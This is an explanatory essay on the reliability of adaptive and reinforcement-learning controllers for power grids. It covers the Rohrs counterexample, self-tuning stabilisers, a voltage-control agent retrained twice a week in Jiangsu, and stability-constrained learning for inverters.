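By about 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers remain stable whatever values their parameters start from. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what those proofs were worth on equipment that differs slightly from its model. Their main example is

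y = [2/(s+1)] · [229/(s²+30s+229)] u.

This formula is a transfer function, which describes how the output y responds to the input u. Each root of a denominator corresponds to one way the system returns to rest. The first factor gives a response that fades as e^(−t). The second gives one that fades as e^(−15t), and it doesn't change the steady output. The controller's designers are assumed to know only about the first factor. Leaving out the second is a reasonable simplification by ordinary engineering standards.

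The control law is u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the command. Learning compares y with the output of a reference model that responds three times as fast as the uncontrolled system. If e is the difference, the two gains change at the rates −e·y and −e·r. They start at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, values at which the system is stable. Rohrs and colleagues then simulated different commands and disturbances, where a disturbance d is an unwanted signal added to the output:

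| Command r | Disturbance d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output settles, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | Output settles, k_y drifts, then unstable |

The proofs assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which is the number of roots in its denominator minus the number in its numerator. The model had a relative degree of one, but the real plant had a relative degree of three. The proofs depend on the fact that, with a relative degree of one, the controlled system's response never lags its input by more than 90 degrees. The two extra roots increase the total lag, which reaches 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 Hz. At that frequency, the learning rule's corrections reinforce the error they should remove.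 At 8 radians per second, the lag is 133 degrees and this does not happen.

The drift in the last two runs has a different cause. A disturbance appears in both e and y, so their product has a nonzero average, which k_y accumulates. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. Filtering the signals did not solve the problem either.

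For a constant command, the steady output equals the command whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y, so the starting gains produce the same steady-state data as k_y = −15 and k_r = 15.5. In the real plant, the loop becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17, although every negative k_y is safe in the simplified model. The learning rule is based on that model, so it moves along the line of gains that give the same steady output until it crosses the real plant's stability limit.

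The theorems were correct, but they did not cover the system engineers would apply them to. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) made the more general point that very small delays omitted from the model are enough to remove the property the proofs depend on. They described the resulting slow drift as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

In a commentary published with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström disagreed about the cause of the drift. He argued that it was to be expected because a constant command can determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two. A command that varied slowly and strongly enough would determine both, and the omitted dynamics would then do no harm. Åström had a stake in the matter, since the criticism extended to a self-tuning regulator he had helped invent. His account explains the runs with constant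 commands, but Rohrs and colleagues had already argued that the variation must be strong at low frequencies in particular, and that even a well-excited system may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. Neither side thought the published algorithms were safe to run unattended on whatever data arrived.

### Bounds, dead zones and freezing

Parameter bounds confine the estimates to a range that engineers choose, and projection moves any estimate that leaves the range back into it. In the example, a bound of k_y ≥ −10 would stop the slow drift well short of −17. The same bound might not prevent the failure at 16.1 radians per second, because the simulated system went unstable while the gains were still well inside the region where theory predicted stability.

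In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that a smooth form of projection keeps an adaptive flight controller robust to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof applies to linear, time-invariant systems whose full internal state the controller can measure. A stabiliser on one generator measures only its own machine, so choosing the stabiliser's bounds still requires a model of the surrounding grid, including how it behaves after losing a line.

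A dead zone stops the algorithm from updating the parameters while the prediction error |y − φᵀθ̂| is below a threshold, so minor disturbances cannot accumulate into drift. Engineers have to set the threshold above the largest persistent disturbance they expect, because otherwise the drift continues. If they set it too high, the controller does not adapt to real but gradual changes in the grid, which were the reason for making it adaptive.

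The algorithm monitors how much φ varies and freezes the estimator when the variation is too small to be informative, updating neither θ̂ nor C. This removes the 152-fold growth, because the algorithm stops discounting old data when it stops learning from new data. A gentler version moves the forgetting factor λ towards 1 on a quiet grid. Åström recommended switching adaptation off when the data are uninformative, advising "don't fit a model to bad data", and offered adding a deliberate test signal as an alternative. ABB chose the test signal, and its stabiliser adds weak noise to its own output while the generator runs steadily.

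Each choice creates a problem for whoever must vouch for the controller. Test signals continually disturb the equipment slightly. A frozen estimator keeps its model of the grid from before the quiet period, and that model may be wrong when the next line trips. The estimator then resumes learning from the disturbance itself, when data are plentiful but least like those from normal operation.

Monitoring also has to cover more than the output. In the drifting simulations, the output looked settled for hundreds of seconds while k_y moved steadily towards its limit, so a display of the output would have reassured an operator. Showing k_y beside its permitted range, or setting an alarm on the size of C, would have given minutes of warning. This supports making parameters readable, but a display of k_y helps only because someone has calculated the limit. A person would have had little chance to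 react to the failure at 16.1 radians per second, which developed within a 20-second simulation.

### Tests on real generators

Several groups later tested self-tuning stabilisers on working machines. Malik, Mao and colleagues (1993) used a 400 MW thermal unit in *Tests with a microcomputer based adaptive synchronous machine stabilizer*. Their design combined least-squares estimation with a variable forgetting factor, which addresses the quiet-grid problem, and a pole-shifting controller that searches for its own value of α. At the University of Alberta, Norum and Bollinger (1993) ran simulations and field tests, reported in *Lab and field tests of a self-tuning power system stabilizer*. In the simulations, their stabiliser markedly improved the damping of a generator's own swings and helped damp swings between regions.

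ABB tested its version on a 45 MVA generator at Feistritz in Austria and a 100 MVA generator at Mainz in Germany (MVA, or megavolt-amperes, is a unit of capacity for active and reactive power combined). At Feistritz, engineers suddenly changed the reactive power and recorded the swing in active power with and without the adaptive stabiliser. ABB reported that the device worked correctly in both tests.

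The manufacturer was assessing its own product, and a comparison with and without the device does not show whether it beats a well-tuned conventional one. The recordings, at half a second per division, can show how a swing dies away after one disturbance, but not whether the parameters drift over a quiet night. ABB's article mentions the injected noise but not parameter bounds, a supervising program or a fallback controller. The stabiliser uses a third-order model of a system of at least ninth order. The same kind of simplification caused the failure in the counterexample, although this doesn't mean that the stabiliser would fail. Rohrs and colleagues studied an invented plant, so their result shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common.

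ABB promoted the lack of settings as an advantage because an engineer could plug the module into an existing voltage regulator without calculating anything. But to simulate the stabiliser, a grid company needs the learning algorithm and the current values of θ̂ and C, which depend on the generator's recent operating conditions.

### Why fixed settings remained the norm

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, wrote that some practitioners distrusted adaptive control with good reason. A series of methods had turned out to have defects that were not obvious at first and usually appeared as unexpected instability. Besides bursting and the counterexample, he described a subtler problem, which is that a model estimated while one controller is running may be valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change based on that model can itself cause instability.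 He aimed to restore confidence by explaining each failure and how to avoid it, and he regarded the counterexample as an overreaching attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms.

Research specifically on stabilisers was also slow to produce the evidence a grid company would want. *Design of an adaptive power system stabilizer*, a University of Manitoba thesis, concluded only that such a device was "a possibility". Its author still had to test the device on more complex network models, work out how to tune the control parameters, and simulate it in closed loop, with the stabiliser acting on the generator.

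A more basic reason is that an adaptive controller's stability depends on the commands and disturbances that arrive, so a successful test with one disturbance is weak evidence that it will be stable under another. In a fixed linear controller, as Rohrs and colleagues noted, disturbances do not affect whether the loop is stable, so engineers can establish stability once for a given grid and add a margin for what the model leaves out. A fixed stabiliser may therefore be much easier to approve, even if it damps swings less well than an adaptive one at most operating points.

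The critics later softened their position. In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone solved these problems. By 1985 they accepted such algorithms where engineers could guarantee stable control in another way, such as switching to a backup controller already known to be stable. On a generator, the obvious backup is the conventional stabiliser that the adaptive one was meant to replace, so engineers would still have to tune it and keep its settings up to date.

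## A voltage-control agent retrained twice a week in Jiangsu

In November 2019, engineers installed a neural-network agent in the control centre of the Jiangsu Electric Power Company, a provincial branch of the State Grid Corporation of China, to control voltage. Its developers retrained it twice a week, so engineers had only three or four days to test each version before the next one arrived. Each retraining could change tens of thousands of parameters at once, whereas ABB's stabiliser adjusts a few coefficients at every time step.

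### From Grid Mind to Jiangsu

The agent grew out of Grid Mind, a project at GEIRI North America, a State Grid research institute in California. (Argonne National Laboratory has since used the name GridMind for a separate operator assistant.) In *Grid Mind*, a set of slides from June 2019, Shi and Wang planned for the program to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of an automated system for running the grid in the long term.

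The first prototype controlled a standard test model with five generators and 14 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which the agent proposes an action and predicts the result, and an operator verifies the proposal before anyone carries it out. The agent then learns from how the grid responds.

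### Inputs, set-points and training

The Jiangsu version covers the high-voltage network of the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power stations with 12 generators in total. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Every five minutes, the agent receives a snapshot from the energy management system with the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus, and the active and reactive power on each line. In less than 20 milliseconds, it returns five voltage set-points, one for each power station, and all the generators at a station use the same one.

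The neural network takes 300 to 500 inputs and has two to five hidden layers of 64 units each. With 400 inputs and three hidden layers, it has about 34,000 parameters.

The developers train it with a method called soft actor–critic. One part, the critic, estimates the total future reward from choosing particular set-points in a particular state. The other part, the actor, is the policy, and training moves it towards set-points that the critic rates highly. The method maximises the expected sum of

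r + αH,

where r is the reward, H (the entropy) measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and α sets how much that spread counts. The extra term keeps the agent trying alternatives during training.

These trials take place in the power-flow program that the control centre's operators use. It calculates the steady voltages and flows that result from given generation, demand and set-points. The program loads a recorded snapshot, the agent proposes five set-points, and the program calculates the result and the reward. The agent stores each attempt in a memory that holds at least 100,000 attempts, and learns from random samples of them. It keeps trying on the same snapshot until no limit is broken and losses have fallen by a set amount, such as 0.5 percent. It also stops if the calculation fails or it uses up its 10 to 40 attempts.

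The developers run several trainings in parallel with different settings. One starts from the best earlier version and learns from new snapshots. The developers then deploy the best-performing version, although they do not define "best-performing". During the six weeks they report on, they ran three trainings at a time and updated them twice a week.

### What the reward favours

The agent should keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u., keep every line within its rating, and reduce the energy lost as heat in the lines. If Δ is the fractional change in losses compared with the original snapshot, the reward is:

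| Result of the proposed set-points | Reward |
|---|---|
| A voltage or line limit is broken | −(overload)/10 − (voltage excess)/100 |
| All limits met, losses fall | 50 − 1,000Δ |
| All limits met, losses unchanged or up by less than 2% | −1 − 50Δ |
| All limits met, losses up by 2% or more | −100 |

If losses fall by 3.64 percent and all limits are met, the agent earns 50 + 36.4 = 86.4. The voltage excess is the sum of (V − 1.07)(V − 0.97) over all buses outside the range. A bus at 1.08 p.u. contributes 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011, so the penalty is 0.000011. Correcting that voltage but raising losses by 1 percent would earn −1.5. The published formula therefore gives a small uncorrected violation a higher score than a correction that raises losses. Measuring voltage in kilovolts would increase the penalty for one 220 kV bus to about 0.5, but leaving the violation uncorrected would still score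 higher.

This matters only when no available correction also reduces losses. If one does, the agent can earn more than 50 by finding it. But an operator would expect a voltage controller to correct the voltage first, and could not tell from the success rate on ordinary days that this agent had a reason not to.

The reward also favours high voltages. Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, and losses fall roughly with the square of the voltage. Raising voltages by 1.9 percent would by itself reduce losses by about 3.6 percent. A bus at 1.069 p.u. counts as fully safe, so the formula has no penalty for using up the margin below the upper limit. The blackout in Spain and Portugal began with voltages that had settled within limits and then rose. Diao and colleagues do not report how close to the limit their agent left the voltages, which operators would need to know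 to judge what further disturbance the grid could withstand.

### Results from six weeks

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the developers collected 7,249 snapshots. Diao and colleagues report that the agent provided "valid controls" in 99.41 percent of them, which leaves about 43 failures. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its range. The agent fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. Losses fell by an average of 3.64 percent after the agent acted.

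Six weeks contain 12,096 five-minute intervals, so the snapshots cover about 60 percent of them. The developers trained only on snapshots for which the power-flow calculation converged on a consistent solution. The missing intervals hardly affect the result if they came from routine interruptions in data collection, but if some are missing because the calculation failed on a stressed grid, the record leaves out the conditions that matter most. The six weeks fell within a single winter, so the snapshots provide little information about summer demand.

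Diao and colleagues did not compare the updated agent with a frozen one. They could have tested whether retraining helped by running the first version on the same snapshots as its successors. If the first version and its successors had all solved 99 percent of the cases, the updates would have added uncertainty without improving control. If the first version had got steadily worse, the rate of decline would have shown how often retraining was necessary. At 20 milliseconds a decision, running an old version on all 7,249 snapshots would take about two and a half minutes, plus the time for power-flow calculations.

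They did not report a comparison with a conventional optimisation program or with constant set-points either. The 3.64 percent therefore shows that the existing set-points could be improved, but not that a learning agent was needed to improve them.

### Whether the agent acted on the grid

The Zhangjiagang agent probably did not control the generators directly. Its developers write that it adjusted the 12 generators' set-points every five minutes and refer to its "real-time application", but they also describe the evidence as numerical simulations in a real-time operating environment. They mention a separate pilot project that would apply voltage control "in a closed-loop form", with the agent's commands switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. They would have had little reason to describe the pilot as a new step if the Zhangjiagang agent had already worked this way.

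*Multi-Objective Real-Time Power Flow Control Method Using Soft Actor-Critic* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2022), the patent on the same method, describes an example test bed in which a screen shows users each command and its expected result. A diagram of the test bed shows a verification step before execution. The agent most probably advised operators while the power-flow program calculated what its advice would have achieved. Operators may have followed some of the advice, but the developers do not say how often.

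Under this reading, the results come from replaying snapshots of a grid that someone or something else controlled, and the agent has one chance to improve each snapshot. In closed-loop control, each snapshot would start from the agent's own previous set-points, so losses would already be low. The agent could not keep reducing them by 0.5 percent every five minutes, since that would add up to almost 6 percent an hour. It would have to learn when to leave the set-points alone, which replay hardly tests. Replay also cannot show whether the agent and the existing automatic voltage control would work against each other.

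Later projects have gone further towards direct control in other settings. 蔡, 李 and colleagues (2024), in *基于深度强化学习的火电机组制粉系统自启停智能决策*, report using reinforcement learning in a closed-loop system that starts and stops coal mills at a 1,000 MW generating unit. A bad decision there mainly affects that unit. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes laboratory tests of an AI voltage controller connected to real equipment, before any field deployment. The researchers wanted to know how the controller would perform when messages arrived late, a problem that simulations can miss. Replayed snapshots would miss it too, because each one is already complete when the agent receives it.

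### Test cases that the agent may have seen

Diao and colleagues write that they created two additional "epochs" of the original data, shuffled everything, and used 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. If this means that they had three identical copies of each snapshot, most test cases also appeared in the training data. Each of a test snapshot's two copies has a 0.2 chance of being outside the training set, so the chance that at least one is inside it is

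1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

An agent could then do well by remembering which set-points had worked.

Removing the copies would not fully solve the problem. A power grid usually changes little in five minutes, so the snapshots just before and after a test case are almost copies of it. After random shuffling, the chance that at least one of those two neighbours is in the training set is again 0.96. It would be better to train on the first four weeks and test on the last two. This would also be closer to how operators would use the agent, since every new version has to handle days after its training data.

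The overlap may not affect the 99.41 percent, which seems to cover all 7,249 snapshots rather than the test set. The developers do not say whether they ran each snapshot through the version then in use before anyone trained on it, which would make the figure a fair record of performance on new data. If they instead calculated it afterwards with a fully trained agent, it mostly measures how well the agent remembers its training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel System Based Quantitative Assessment and Self-evolution for Artificial Intelligence*, find almost no standard framework for evaluating this kind of AI objectively, which helps explain why a headline figure can be published without these details.

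### Two sets of set-points

A high success rate can hide how few responses an agent has learned. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, Thayer and Overbye (2020) rebuilt the experiment with the earlier prototype, Grid Mind, on the 14-bus model. Their agent chose one of five settings for each of five generators, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible actions. With every line in service, it corrected the voltages in all 5,000 test cases using only two of these actions.

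This was possible because every test case began with voltages that were too high. Lowering the set-points in roughly the same way always worked, and an engineer could have written down the two sets by hand. In the standard 14-bus model, three generators start with their voltage set above the limit of 1.05 p.u., and even at the highest demand in the experiment, no voltage falls below about 1.01 p.u. while every line is in service.

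When Thayer and Overbye disconnected one line in each case, the success rate fell to 83.8 percent. If its first action failed, the agent sometimes repeated it until it ran out of attempts, or went round the same sequence of actions. They then made the cases much harder by varying demand more widely and changing which generators were running. For cases that began with a voltage outside its range, the results were:

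| Controller in the harder 14-bus test | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 16.5% |
| Learning agent with only voltages as input | 6.0% |
| The same agent, barred from repeating an action | 31.8% |
| Best learning agent | 36.2% |
| Simple rule: adjust the generator nearest the worst voltage | 40.8% |

Thayer and Overbye suspect that the simple rule solved nearly every solvable case, which would mean the best agents did fairly well. But the rule still did better, and an operator could follow it.

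These results concern a rebuilt prototype. The Jiangsu agent may have learned a more complex policy, because it chooses from a continuous range of set-points and learned from real snapshots. Nobody has published the equivalent count for it, although the developers could make one from the agent's log without interpreting any of the 34,000 parameters. If its five outputs hardly varied, a fixed setting could replace the agent. If they varied with demand, engineers could plot the relationship and compare it before and after each update. Listing the prototype's actions revealed a policy simple enough to predict, which the success rate had not shown, though such a list does not explain why a network chose those actions.

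Thayer and Overbye also found that training does not always succeed. On a 500-bus model, they ran each training three times, changing only the random starting numbers. Both with and without line outages, one of the three agents performed clearly worse than choosing actions at random. Anyone who retrains a controller twice a week takes that risk about 100 times a year. Training several versions and choosing the best reduces the risk, provided the selection test can detect a bad one.

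### How much a few days can prove

Suppose that a version makes n decisions without a failure, and that each decision has the same independent chance p of failing. The largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or 1,008 in half a week:

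| Decisions without a failure | Time needed | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures that rate would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | 1 day | 1.0% | 3 a day |
| 1,008 | 3.5 days | 0.3% | 6 a week |
| 7,249 | 25 days | 0.04% | 1 in 8 days |
| 300,000 | 2.9 years | 0.001% | 1 a year |

A version that has no failures during its half-week in service could therefore still have a failure rate of almost one a day. Showing that it fails no more than once in 100,000 decisions would take nearly three years, and by then the developers would have put about 300 newer versions into service.

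Most decisions are also easy. Voltages were outside their range in only 14 percent of the Jiangsu snapshots, about 85 in each of the 12 half-weeks. Even if a version corrected all 85, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 3.5 percent. Combining the half-weeks gives a larger sample, but it measures average performance across versions that no longer exist. That average applies to the next version only if retraining always produces agents of similar quality, which the 500-bus results give reason to doubt.

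Choosing the best of three versions introduces another bias. Suppose each version fails in 0.6 percent of cases and developers test all three on 600 snapshots. Each would have 3.6 failures on average. But if their errors are unrelated, the version with the fewest would have only about two, so its measured failure rate would be little more than half its true rate. To estimate the true rate, the developers need data they did not use to choose the version.

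All these figures assume independent decisions, which consecutive snapshots are not. If the chance of failure is high at 18:00 on a cold evening, it is probably high at 18:05 as well. In a simple model where each outcome has correlation ρ with the one before, n decisions carry about as much information as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, the 1,008 decisions count as 53, and the bound rises from 0.3 percent to almost 6 percent. The three years become 54. Nobody has published the real correlation for Jiangsu, so these are only illustrations, but positive correlation always makes the evidence weaker than the number of snapshots suggests.

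Replay avoids the wait, because a company that has stored 300,000 snapshots can run each new version on all of them in under two hours, not counting the power-flow calculations. A version that fails in replay should not go into service. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test has to leave out the snapshots used for training, and because developers who keep choosing versions by their score on one collection will gradually fit their agents to it. Three years of records also mostly describe the grid before the changes that prompted retraining.

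Engineers can create difficult cases without waiting for real ones by adding simulated line outages to recent snapshots. The patent's training process includes random outages of one or two components. Testing every new version on a separate set of simulated outages would be more informative than another week of normal operation, but the probability of each outage in the test would be assumed rather than measured.

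### Checking each action

The follow-up paper *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar agent for a province in eastern China, with a check that avoids much of this problem. Before anyone implements an action, a power-flow program applies it to the latest snapshot and calculates the resulting voltages and flows. This check is a simple form of shield, and it stays the same when the agent changes. If it rejects an unsafe action, the existing set-points can remain in place, so a bad update loses some energy savings but does not cause a voltage violation.

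With such a check, the 99.41 percent would measure how often the agent is useful, and the check would have to supply the evidence for safety. That evidence can build up over three years and 300 versions because the check carries over from one update to the next. This makes frequent retraining easier to justify. The paper recommends updating the agent every day, so each version would make only 288 decisions.

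The agent corrected every voltage violation in testing and reduced losses by about 1 percent on average, compared with 3.64 percent in Zhangjiagang. The control centre's conventional automatic voltage control was already running, and the agent looked for further improvements. This is a more demanding baseline than one with no other optimisation, but the networks differ, so the smaller reduction does not show that the Zhangjiagang figure was inflated. The result also does not support the paper's claim of superior performance over existing approaches, because any second program that searches for remaining savings may find some.

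A power-flow check covers only steady conditions on the grid as the snapshot shows it. It does not calculate the swings as the grid settles at the new voltages, and a set-point that is safe now may be unsafe after a line trips. For a network like Zhangjiagang's, operators could repeat the calculation with each of the 100 or so lines removed, which allows three seconds per line in a five-minute window.

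The check also relies on the same model of the grid as the agent, which learned by trial in the same kind of program. If the model overstates how much reactive power a generator can absorb, the agent may learn to rely on capacity the generator does not have, and the check will approve its actions. AEMO's simulations had a similar weakness in 2016, when they left out the wind farms' limits on repeated voltage dips. Operators can look for such errors by comparing the voltages predicted for each action with those measured five minutes later, after allowing for changes in demand. They can track that difference from one version to the next without knowing the network's parameters, but only if the agent's set-points reach the generators.

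## Voltage controllers that stay stable after every update

The power-flow check proposed for the province in eastern China needs a central computer, a current model of the grid and time to run. Inverters on local networks have to correct voltage faster than the check can run, often without a link to any control centre. Several research groups have therefore restricted what inverters can learn, so that one stability proof covers every version of an inverter's control rule. If the proof holds, perhaps no one needs to understand the version in use.

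### A learned curve at each inverter

Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, give each inverter a curve that converts the voltage at its own terminals into a rate of change of reactive power. The rate is zero while the voltage is within 5 percent of nominal. Above that range, the inverter reduces its injection of reactive power, and the reduction is faster at higher voltages. Below the range, it increases its injection. The curve is monotone, meaning that the rate never increases as the voltage rises.

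A small neural network represents the curve. If x is the amount by which the voltage exceeds the upper limit, the network calculates

w₁·max(x, 0) + w₂·max(x − c₂, 0) + w₃·max(x − c₃, 0) + …,

and the inverter reduces its injection at that rate. The slope is w₁ until x reaches c₂, then w₁ + w₂ until x reaches c₃, and so on. With weights of 2, 3 and −1, the slopes are 2, 5 and 4, so the curve keeps rising even though one weight is negative. Learning can move the weights and breakpoints as long as every running total of the weights stays positive. The designers build this condition into the network, so no training step can break it. They took the construction from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020), which used monotone curves to control frequency.

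The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator. Each run starts from random voltage violations, and the training objective penalizes both voltage deviations and control effort.

### Why one proof covers every version

Most local networks branch out from a substation like a tree. A common approximation for such a network is

v = Xq + c,

where v lists the voltages at the inverters, q lists their reactive power and c collects everything the inverters do not control. Each entry of the matrix X gives the effect of one inverter's reactive power on the voltage at one bus. It depends on how much line the two have in common on their paths to the substation. X is symmetric and positive definite, which means that eᵀXe is positive for every list of numbers e other than all zeros.

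If the curves set the rate of change, dq/dt = u(v), then dv/dt = Xu(v). Let v* be the target voltages and e = v − v* the errors. The proof uses one number to measure how far the whole network is from its target:

V = ½eᵀX⁻¹e.

For a single bus this is e²/(2X). V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = eᵀX⁻¹·Xu = eᵀu = e₁u₁ + e₂u₂ + … + eₙuₙ.

X cancels out. Each remaining term is negative if the inverter acts to reduce its own voltage error and zero if it does nothing. With a target of 1.00 p.u. at every bus, any set of monotone curves therefore makes V fall until every inverter's voltage is back within range. Control engineers call a quantity like V a Lyapunov function.

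V depends on the grid's properties and the target, but not on the learned parameters, so it does not jump when an update replaces one monotone curve with another, and it continues to fall under the new curve. The same is true if only half the inverters have received the update. A function that works this way for every controller in a family is called a common Lyapunov function.

Shi and colleagues used a different function, ½uᵀXu, built from the curves, to prove that any fixed set of curves is stable. But updating the curves also changes this function. For example, doubling the slope at a single bus immediately quadruples the function's value. Extending the guarantee to controllers that change in service requires the version with X⁻¹, which appears, apart from the factor of ½, in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan,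 Feng and colleagues, 2025).

The extension requires the target v* to stay the same, because moving it can raise V. Learning must also not flatten the curves indefinitely, which a minimum slope prevents. If every update halved the slopes, V would never rise, but it could level off with voltages still out of range.

### Two stable systems that are unstable together

Certifying each version separately would not be enough. The control theorist Michael Branicky published a well-known counterexample in 1998. With time in suitable units, his two systems have the matrices

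A = [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1] and B = [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Under A, for instance, two quantities x and y follow dx/dt = −0.1x + y and dy/dt = −10x − 0.1y. Either system alone spirals in towards zero, shrinking by about 18 percent per turn. A follows a tall, narrow spiral, while B follows a low, wide one.

Suppose B is in control whenever x and y have the same sign, and A whenever their signs differ. B moves the point from x = 0 and y = 1 along its wide spiral to x = 3.0 and y = 0. A then moves it along its tall spiral to x = 0 and y = −9.1. After a full turn, the point is 82 times as far from zero as when it started.

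Each system has its own valid Lyapunov function, 10x² + y² for A and x² + 10y² for B. But during the first quarter-turn, while B is running, A's function rises from 1 to about 90. So a certificate for one version does not guarantee stability while another version is running.

The risk of instability depends on how often the controller changes. In this example, a switch can multiply the Lyapunov function by at most 10, and either system takes just under six turns to reduce it tenfold. The combination is therefore stable if each version stays in control for at least six turns. An agent retrained twice a week is unlikely to fail in this way. The risk is greater with continuous learning. It is also greater when a fallback controller takes over whenever a measurement crosses a threshold, because the switching then depends on the state of the grid, as in Branicky's example. If all the versions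 share a common Lyapunov function, the combination is stable at any switching speed.

### How steep a curve may be

Real inverters act in steps, so they can overshoot. As in the voltage example at the start, each step multiplies the error at a single bus by 1 − Xk, where k is the gain. With X = 0.1, the error shrinks only if the gain is below 20. A gain of 5 halves the error at each step, while a gain of 25 increases it by half, even though both control rules are monotone.

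With several buses, let K be the table with each inverter's gain on its diagonal. The change in V over one step is

−eᵀKe + ½eᵀKXKe.

The first term is the correction and the second is the overshoot. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) derives the corresponding limit on the curves' slopes, which is (2/ΔT)X⁻¹ for a step of length ΔT.

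The limit for one inverter depends on its neighbours. Suppose ten inverters connect at almost the same point and every entry of X is close to 0.1. If all ten have gain k, their shared error changes by a factor of 1 − 10 × 0.1 × k = 1 − k at each step. At a gain of 5, the error grows fourfold at every step, even though each inverter would have passed a test on its own. Choosing a safe maximum slope therefore requires a model of the grid, although keeping the curves monotone does not.

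Feng and colleagues argue that this limit rarely matters because inverters typically sample thousands of times a second. For their 13-bus test network, they calculate that any rate above 0.82 steps per second is enough. However, their experiments used one step per second, and at that rate, curves about 22 percent steeper would have reached the limit. They checked the slopes after training, which works for a frozen policy, but a controller that learns in service would need the limit enforced at every update.

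*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) builds such limits into the neural network. The simplest choice gives every bus the same maximum slope, 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of X. Optimising the limits bus by bus lowered the average cost by about 5 percent compared with the uniform limit and about 18 percent compared with the best linear controller.

### Results in simulation

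Shi and colleagues tested their method on a model of a 56-bus network belonging to Southern California Edison, with solar plants and controllers at five buses. Feng and colleagues used standard test networks with 13 and 123 buses. Each test consisted of 500 voltage violations. The middle columns show the average number of steps until the voltages recovered:

| Test network | Linear rule | Learned, monotone | Learned, unconstrained | Cases the unconstrained policy failed to correct |
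|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 buses | 48.4 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 30–40% |
| 13 buses | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | about 4% |
| 123 buses | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57% |

The monotone policies corrected every case. On the 56-bus network, they recovered 34 percent faster than a linear rule with an untuned gain. When Feng and colleagues made the comparison fairer by letting the learning program choose the linear gains too, the advantage was 16 to 30 percent. On the single-phase 13-bus network, the monotone policy recovered about as fast as a central controller that knew X and planned 30 steps ahead. The monotone policy computed an action in 0.37 milliseconds, while the central controller took 450 milliseconds.

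When the unconstrained policy succeeded, it was often much faster. On the three-phase 13-bus network, it needed 5.4 steps on average, compared with 14.6 for the monotone policy. Feng and colleagues interpret the monotone policy's slower response as a tradeoff for guaranteed stability. But the 5.4 average covers only the 34 percent of cases that the unconstrained policy solved, which may have been the easier ones, while the 14.6 average covers all 500. The slowdown from guaranteeing stability is probably smaller than these averages suggest, and comparing both policies on the same cases would show how much smaller.

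By the rule of three, 500 successes alone are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6 percent. The proof adds confidence about untested cases, if its assumptions hold for them.

### Gains that change in service

The controllers in the studies above learned in a simulator. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) proposes inverters that keep adjusting themselves on the grid. Each inverter uses a linear rule with a single gain. It holds the gain fixed for several steps, records its own voltage errors, calculates a better gain, and moves that gain back into a permitted range if it falls outside.

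The learning program minimises the sum of eᵀX⁻¹e over the recorded steps, which is twice V, plus a penalty on large gains. Calculating how one inverter's gain affects a total for the whole network would normally require X and everyone's measurements. Dong and Cui prove that each inverter's own record is enough, because X is symmetric. In the shortest version, the slope of the total with respect to the gain k is

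−2e₀e₁ + λk,

where e₀ and e₁ are two successive errors at that inverter and λ sets the penalty. If both errors have the same sign, the correction was too weak and the first term raises the gain. If the sign has flipped, the inverter overshot and the gain falls. An engineer could explain any update made by this rule in one sentence.

The calculation is exact only if nothing else disturbs the voltage during the recording. A passing cloud can therefore produce a worse gain, but not an unstable one if the permitted range is right. Engineers still need to know something about X to choose that range. When the grid is quiet and the errors are close to zero, only the penalty remains in the formula, so each round lowers the gain until it reaches its minimum. The inverters would then respond slowly to the first disturbance after a calm night.

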